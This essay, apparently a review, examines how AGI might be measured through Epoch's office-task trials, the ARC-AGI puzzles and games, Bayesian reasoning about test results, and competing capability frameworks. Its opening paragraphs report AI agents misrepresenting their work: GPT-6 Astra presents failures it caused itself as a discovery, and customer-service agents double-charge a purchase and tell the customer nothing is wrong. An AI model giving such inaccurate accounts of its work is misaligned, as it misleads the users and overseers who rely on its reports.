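The models did best on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, and worst where they had to use judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but crammed so much into one chart that its point was unclear. An Epoch designer drew a simple one.

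Similar mistakes occur in the freelance projects. In the index's original tests, 45.6 per cent of failures involved work below a professional standard and 35.7 per cent involved incomplete or malformed files, according to figures that a reader posted under Hong and colleagues' article. Those figures describe much older models, and incomplete files may be rarer now. The lasting problem seems to be that models produce plausible work without detecting its errors. In customer service, too, agents have processed the same purchase twice and told the customer that nothing was wrong.

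Epoch's test is harsher than it looks. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops each task once a model can do it, the results will always show that no model can do the remaining tasks. Counting the tasks Epoch has dropped might be more informative. Human employees also get comments on their drafts, and a new recruit with one attempt and nobody to ask might fail some of these tasks too. Scoring a few recruits under the same rules would provide the missing human baseline.

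### Skill that data can buy

Chollet would not be satisfied even if a model passed all of Epoch's tasks. As with chess, developers with enough data can use it to reach almost any level of skill at a task they have chosen in advance. A company could collect ten years of Epoch's charts, experiments and corrections and train a model to imitate them. The model might then do the job well, which is all Epoch needs, but fail when Epoch started a new kind of project.

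Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weights, the measure is an average over a range of tasks of

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the practice it gets. Generalisation difficulty is how much the test differs from that practice. If one program reaches a given chess rating after a thousand games and another needs fifty million, they would rank equally in an ordinary contest. But by Chollet's measure the first is far more intelligent, provided its designers didn't build in more knowledge of chess.

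Nobody can calculate this for a real model, because its relevant knowledge is spread through an enormous amount of training text. Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) approximates the idea with puzzles that need very little prior knowledge, roughly what people know from early childhood about objects, counting and shapes. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

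In one of the public puzzles, the first grid has wandering green lines on a black background. In the second, the black squares enclosed by the green lines have turned yellow, while shapes with a gap in the outline remain unfilled. Most people see the rule within seconds. The next puzzle has a different rule, so solving this one gives little direct help, and the organisers keep the final test puzzles hidden.

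*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the hidden puzzles of the first edition scored 97 and 98 per cent. For the harder second edition, ARC-AGI-2, the organisers gave each puzzle to between two and ten members of the public and kept only those that at least two had solved. The common claim that people can solve 100 per cent of ARC-AGI-2 therefore refers to the group's combined results. A puzzle that eight out of ten people failed could still qualify, so one person might score well below 100 per cent.

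### From grids to games

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with turn-based games. Players know which actions are available but not what the actions do or how to win. In one game, the player has to get through a maze past guards and moving patrols, and must discover by trial and error that the patrols matter. Because players have to work out the goal themselves, the games are more like a first day in a new job than the older puzzles were.

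About 500 members of the public provided the human baseline. The organisers did not select them for skill or experience with puzzles, and paid them $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. Each person had one attempt at each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the organisers dropped or revised any game that was too difficult. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it, so the machine is compared with the more successful players.

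Scores on both editions rose very quickly. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) reported a score of 3 per cent for OpenAI's o3 on that edition in May 2025. ARC Prize reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6 per cent by December, and in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent. On ARC-AGI-3, the best early score was Claude Opus 4.6's 0.50 per cent, according to R&D World. Claude Opus 5 was still at 30.2 per cent in July 2026, but GPT-6 Astra achieved a near-perfect score in September.

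A model's score depends heavily on how the organisers connect it to the games. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. An adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories to fit its context window. The standard scores below for the two November models come from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both 2026), and the other figures come from ARC Prize.

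| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 93.8% | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* argues that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup, which is also the same for every company's model. The adapted setup is arguably fairer for comparison with people, because the human players kept their memories between moves. Memory evidently mattered more than thinking time, since GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapted setup with its reasoning effort switched off, far above its best result in the standard one.

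Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI's draft announcement gave an ARC-AGI-3 score of 98.6 per cent and the published version 99.99. In ARC Prize's results, the adapted score is 98.6 at the maximum reasoning effort and 99.9 one or two settings lower, so OpenAI probably just switched to the higher-scoring run.

At maximum effort in the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised the organisers, who had expected machines to need more exploration than people even when they won. Astra devised a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and the order of its planned moves.

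Astra was much less efficient with money. A full run in the adapted setup cost about $19,000, enough to buy nearly 1,500 human attempts at a game at the rate ARC Prize paid its testers, before bonuses. Chollet defines intelligence in terms of experience rather than cost, so the expense doesn't count against Astra's intelligence in his sense, though it would matter to an employer.

### Were the puzzles diagnostic?

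ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, calls Astra's result a step change but doesn't call Astra an AGI. Its post on the results, which Chollet reviewed before publication, repeats its statement from the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a top score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas the real world is open-ended. Chollet had taken the same position in December 2024, when o3 did unexpectedly well on the first edition. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

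Chollet's position is consistent, and it means that no single result can refute his theory. It also means that an edition of ARC can show that a machine still lacks something, but not that it has general intelligence. Recent results are a reason for caution even about what a low score shows. A score below 1 per cent in March looked like evidence of a deep deficiency in learning, but within six months the deficiency had mostly gone. Other models with scores close to zero were already doing hours of skilled programming.

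The choice of puzzles partly explains this. The organisers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, so each new edition starts with a wide gap between the two, much as examples of Moravec's paradox do. The size of that gap is a poor predictor of how long it will last.

Some of Astra's skill may also come from special preparation by its developers. Hidden games prevent a model from memorising the answers, but a company could still write thousands of similar games and train on those. By Chollet's formula, the score would then rise because the model had more experience. ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions a model takes within a game, so it can't detect this kind of practice. OpenAI has not said enough about Astra's training to show whether this happened. Special preparation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however, because the same model also controlled a simulated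 household robot nearly as well as specialised systems did.

Gary Marcus has long argued that AI needs explicit models of how the world works, and he was pleased to see Astra build them. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the key unknown was how robust this ability is, and he expected plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks. Epoch's trial the following month supported that prediction, since Astra misread the results of an experiment it had set up.

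A richer game, Slay the Spire, suggests where the limits might be. It is a long strategy game in which players build a deck of cards. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98 per cent of its runs at the basic difficulty but 17 per cent at the hardest, compared with an estimated 85 per cent for top human players at the hardest setting. The models' training data probably included a great deal about the game, which is nearly ten years old, so Epoch also tested them on the sequel, released in 2026. The sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's, and Astra won 35 per cent of its runs there, while top players won about 95 per cent.

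Those players are experts with a lot of practice, so the comparison doesn't show who learns faster. To find out, Epoch could give newcomers and a model the same number of runs at the next new game and compare how their win rates rise.

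## What success or failure at a task can show

A result at a task is evidence of general ability only if a system with general ability is more likely to produce it than a system without. The ratio of those two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule uses it to update an opinion:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result | general) / P(result | narrow).

Suppose an observer thinks a system has a 10 per cent chance of having general ability, or odds of 1 to 9. The table uses invented probabilities for two tests, beating a strong club player at chess and clearing up a stranger's kitchen.

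| Result | Probability if general | Probability if narrow | Likelihood ratio | New chance of general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins at chess | 90% | 88% | 1.02 | 10.2% |
| Loses at chess | 10% | 12% | 0.83 | 8.5% |
| Clears the kitchen | 30% | 2% | 15 | 62.5% |
| Fails to clear it | 70% | 98% | 0.71 | 7.4% |

The chess result is little evidence either way about general ability, because developers can build a narrow program that wins about as often as a general system would. Clearing the kitchen is strong evidence of general ability because few narrow systems could do it, but failing is only weak evidence against it, since a robot might understand the job and still drop the plates. If the robot's hands were as good as a person's and a general system succeeded 90 per cent of the time, a failure would cut the chance of general ability to about 1 per cent.

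Before 1997, people who regarded chess as a mark of intelligence were in effect assuming that a narrow program had almost no chance of beating a champion. Deep Blue's win that year showed that they had underestimated that chance.

A similar disagreement underlies the debate over whether human-level AI already exists. In a *Nature* comment article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered that it does. They wanted to judge machines' intelligence by behaviour, as people judge one another's. According to a University of California article by Johnson, they set out three tiers of evidence: adequate conversation, expert work such as winning olympiad gold medals, and revolutionary discoveries. They judged that the best models had reached the first two.

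The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied in the comments on Daily Nous's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* that the same behaviour is weaker evidence in a machine than in a person. A shopper can usually recognise real fruit at a glance, but should look more closely after learning that many people have been making convincing fakes. Chollet's argument about chess has the same form.

Maudlin's objection is strong against any single test, but weaker against a long and varied series. Five successes with a likelihood ratio of 2 each would have a combined ratio of 32, which would raise the observer's probability from 10 per cent to 78. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if a narrow system's chances on the five tests are independent. If its developers trained it on material close to all five, the five successes may provide little more evidence than one.

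### Exams written for people

Writers of science exams leave out questions that anyone able to take the exam could answer, such as whether a watermelon can be folded. The computer scientist Ernest Davis warned in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence* that this makes such exams misleading as tests of machines. A program might answer a question from a New York eighth-grade exam about what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts, but not know whether a watermelon can be folded.

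Davis gave three further reasons for caution. Examiners set the difficulty of questions by how well people answer them, so a machine may get the hard ones right and the easy ones wrong. A change in format that a person wouldn't notice can alter a machine's score. A machine that is usually right may occasionally make a bizarre and disastrous mistake that a short test is unlikely to catch.

One of his examples shows how a program can pass a test without the ability it is meant to measure. Researchers had collected pairs of sentences to test whether programs could tell if the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Crowd workers wrote the second sentences, and when they needed a contradiction they often just added a negation. A program could therefore classify the pairs fairly well without using the first sentence.

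Most of Davis's examples involve systems from 2020 or earlier. He noted that a champion Go program could not represent a board with 20 lines a side instead of 19. A current language model can at least discuss such a board. But his general warning still applies. An agent could pass more than a third of τ-bench's original airline tasks by doing nothing, which no manager would design a staff test to catch. Researchers can reduce the problem by rewording questions and testing basic knowledge they would take for granted in a person.

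### Abilities instead of tasks

José Hernández-Orallo argued in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* that researchers should measure abilities instead of tasks, because success at one task is weak evidence of success at another. Computers became superhuman at chess in the late 1990s but needed about 20 more years, and completely different methods, to match people at Go. Robot vacuum cleaners were common in homes when no robot could properly clear a table. He proposed 14 abilities, including navigation, planning and understanding other minds, and treated two abilities as separate if a system could conceivably have one without the other.

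Researchers can measure an ability only by setting tasks, however, so they still have to infer the ability from the results. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) questions the common assumption that success on benchmarks reflects a single underlying trait, intelligence. Measuring 14 traits instead of one still requires this kind of inference but makes it easier to check. If a planning score reflects planning ability, it should predict how a system does on new planning tasks that look nothing like the original ones.

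*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI models on ten abilities, each worth 10 per cent. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of human test results. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent in total, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

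Such a profile is useful mainly because it can expose what Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to hide a weakness. A model with a long context window can hold a whole software project in its context and seem to remember it, then start the next conversation with no memory of it. A test of the finished software alone would miss this. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are consistent with this pattern, since it did far better in the setup that preserved its earlier reasoning.

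Adding the ten scores together can hide a serious weakness again. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore compares different ways of averaging them. With scores x₁ to x₁₀ between 0 and 1, a generalised mean is

M<sub>p</sub> = ((x₁ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p),

and a lower p gives more weight to the weakest abilities. For GPT-5's scores, p = 1 is the ordinary average, 57 per cent, and p = 0.5 gives 49 per cent. As p approaches zero, so does the result, because of the missing memory. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend publishing the whole profile.

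A harder problem is that their categories come from people. Hernández-Orallo had warned that different skills can be grouped together only because people who are good at one tend to be good at the other. A machine may have one without the other. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the precise human standard, but points out that the definition leaves open whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when prompted.

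The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, rates AI on nine separate five-level scales instead of giving it a total score. This makes it easy to show that a system is better at writing than at cleaning. The scales include language, vision, manipulation and robotic intelligence. The OECD rated the language models of GPT-4o's time at about level 3 for language, and GPT-4o itself at level 2 for social interaction. On the scale for knowledge, learning and memory, summarising information is a typical level 3 task and housework is level 4.

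Each level still combines skills that a system may not acquire together. To reach level 5 in language, a system must handle humour, pick up any language from little data and keep learning throughout its life. The problem-solving scale has the same weakness, as the OECD placed language models at level 3 for handling problems in everyday wording but closer to level 1 for the kinds of problem they could solve.

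### Depth and breadth

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) still rates AI systems by the tasks they can do, but separates how well a system does them from how many it can do. A system is "emerging" if it is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better, and "competent" if it does at least as well as half of skilled adults. It is "expert" if it does at least as well as 90 per cent of them, "exceptional" at 99 per cent, and "superhuman" if it beats everyone. The paper rates Deep Blue as an exceptional narrow system and the ChatGPT of 2023 as an emerging general one.

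On this scheme, a win at chess counts towards depth but adds almost nothing to breadth. Morris and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, also require less evidence to show that a system isn't an AGI at a given level than to show that it is. A critic need only find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't, while its supporters need it to pass most of a large and growing set of tasks, including new ones that the testers add. They say that Gary Marcus's five tasks, such as understanding a novel, could therefore show that a system isn't an AGI, but perhaps not that it is one.

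They did not choose the tasks or say how many a system must pass, and those choices could decide the result. The strongest models of late 2026 would rank above nearly all mathematicians at proving theorems but still fall short of Epoch AI's employees at office work. Their measured level of general ability therefore depends on how many tasks of each kind are on the list.

### Is there a milestone to test for?

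Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the search for a decisive test is misguided. Their AI Snake Oil article *AGI is not a milestone* contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb, whose success was obvious and changed world politics almost at once. They expect AI to affect the economy over decades, as companies redesign their work around it, with no threshold at which everything changes.

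They also find a flaw in each of three kinds of definition. Some use AI's effects, such as outperforming people at most economically valuable work. But those effects also depend on the world, since even a brilliant system can't do a medical researcher's whole job if nobody lets it run trials on patients. Others require a system to understand and reason as people do, which is hard to observe from outside. The rest use test scores, and developers can train for the tests. A model with internet access could even become superhuman at chess by downloading a chess engine.

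These are good reasons not to expect AI to reach human-level competence on a single dramatic day, but a gradual change can still be measured. Chen and colleagues accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but argue that people clearly fall on one side of it and pocket calculators on the other. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that they care about AI's effects, not about its inner workings for their own sake. Tests can help to answer a different question, which is whether a machine can learn as flexibly as a person.

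For a few years, AGI was a milestone in at least one contract. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. It also reports that, under a revised agreement in October 2025, an expert panel would verify any such announcement. According to the blogger natlikethat, in *Why there is no AGI*, the companies replaced the AGI clause with a fixed date in 2032 in April 2026.

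### Should physical skill count?

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, play office politics, "grease a car" and "have a fight", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. Many later definitions leave out physical skills. Morris and colleagues say physical skill makes a system more general but isn't required. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude it because they want to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors".

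Chen and colleagues cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. Two readers of Daily Nous were unconvinced. Daniel Story pointed out that the article defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can, and that controlling a body is arguably one of them. Will Conner suggested that a general intelligence may need to act on its surroundings and learn from the results, something it could do without a human body. Hawking's case shows that intelligence can survive the loss of movement, but he had grown up walking, handling things and seeing the results.

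*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later framework from Google DeepMind, does include motor control, as part of an ability it calls generation. It separates carrying out an action from deciding which action to attempt. This distinction helps in interpreting a failure on the kitchen test, which could come from poor hardware, clumsy control or a misunderstanding of the job.

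Researchers could separate these causes by having a person take over either the decisions or the physical work. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) observes that a person steering a robot should be about as intelligent as the person alone. If that person also drops the plates, the hardware is probably the cause. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, people recorded the demonstrations by steering the simulated robot through its chores, so its body can't be the main reason the software fails. Alternatively, a model could watch through a camera and give instructions to a person, who would follow them literally. If the kitchen ended up clean, that would show that the model understood the job and lacked only the physical skill.

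Whether physical skill should count depends on the claim being tested. An AI that does the full range of tasks people do must be able to install a sink and lift a patient, so a robot's failure at kitchen work is direct evidence that AI has not reached that standard. The same failure is much weaker evidence that the model controlling the robot lacks understanding.

### Which people, and with what tools?

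*Pathways to AGI* (2026) concludes that human-level intelligence is "neither a neutral target nor a single threshold". The main proposals differ in which people they use as the standard and in how they treat physical skill.

| Proposal | Human standard | Physical skill |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Adults who have the skill in question | Not required |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Left out |
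| Burnell and colleagues | A representative sample of adults who finished secondary school | Includes motor control |
| OECD | Full human ability, at level 5 | Has its own scales |

For specialised work, the choice of whom to compare a system with can make an enormous difference. Suppose 1 per cent of adults can draft a sound contract, and a system does better than a fifth of them. It then beats 99.2 per cent of all adults, but an employer would still prefer most of the people who can draft one. Morris and colleagues would compare the system only with people who can do the work. This makes sense for someone deciding whom to hire, but comparing a machine with a specialist in every field demands more breadth than any person has. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore avoid what they call a "superhuman aggregate" of everyone's skills.

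An average standard can also be stricter than it sounds. Burnell and colleagues would rank a system against their sample of people on each of ten abilities, and they describe one possible system that scores above the human median on all ten. If the abilities were independent, only one person in 1,024 would do that. People who are good at one tend to be good at the others, but even if every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a normal distribution, the share would be only one in 11. A system could therefore fall slightly below the median on one ability and still resemble an ordinary person, but not if it scored zero for long-term memory.

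The comparison between AI and people also depends on which tools the people use. Hernández-Orallo argues that people should take tests with the tools they normally use, because hardly anyone now writes without a spellchecker or finds an address without a phone. Morris and colleagues suggest that a fair comparison for a self-driving car may be a person in a car with modern safety features. Swiss Re's study of Waymo came close to this by using insurance claims from drivers of recent car models.

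Burnell and colleagues want people to have at least the same tools as the AI, but a tool can change what a test measures. A history quiz that normally tests memory becomes a test of searching if candidates can look things up. If people may also use AI, the standard they set rises with every new model, and a machine could beat them only when they used its help badly. An unaided person is therefore the better standard for measuring a machine's own ability. Testers deciding whether the machine can replace a worker should compare it with a worker who has their full set of tools.

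### Moving the goalposts

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that when machines acquire an ability once thought uniquely human, people decide it was merely mechanical. Chess lost its standing as a sign of intelligence after Deep Blue's victory. In 2025, judges in a version of the Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans, and Scientific American notes that the result barely made the news.

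Bayes' rule limits how far people can consistently do this. The chance that an observer gives to general ability before a test must equal the average of the chances after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. In the kitchen example, the observer expects a success with a probability of 4.8 per cent, and

0.048 × 62.5% + 0.952 × 7.4% ≈ 10%.

Since failure at a task lowers the estimate of how close AI is to human-level competence, success has to raise it. A critic who said machines couldn't think because they couldn't hold a conversation can't dismiss their success at it as meaningless, unless they have learned something new about the test.

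Critics sometimes learn something new from a machine's success. Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess, which gave people a good reason to lower their opinion of chess as a test. An objection is also more credible if critics raised it before a machine passed the test. Doubts about the Turing test meet this condition, because a simple chatbot showed in the 1960s how easily people could be fooled. In *ARC Prize 2025*, the organisers likewise said in advance that they would keep replacing their tests as AI improved.

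Writing a new version of a dropped test can often settle the dispute over it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023, close to the 90 per cent of human experts. Some of that rise may have come from models learning the published questions. If a model does as well on new questions of the same kind and difficulty, it has the knowledge the test was meant to measure, and critics who still dismiss the result are changing the standard after the model has met it. If its score falls sharply, as several models' scores did on Mercor's new office tasks, the old test probably overstated the model's ability.
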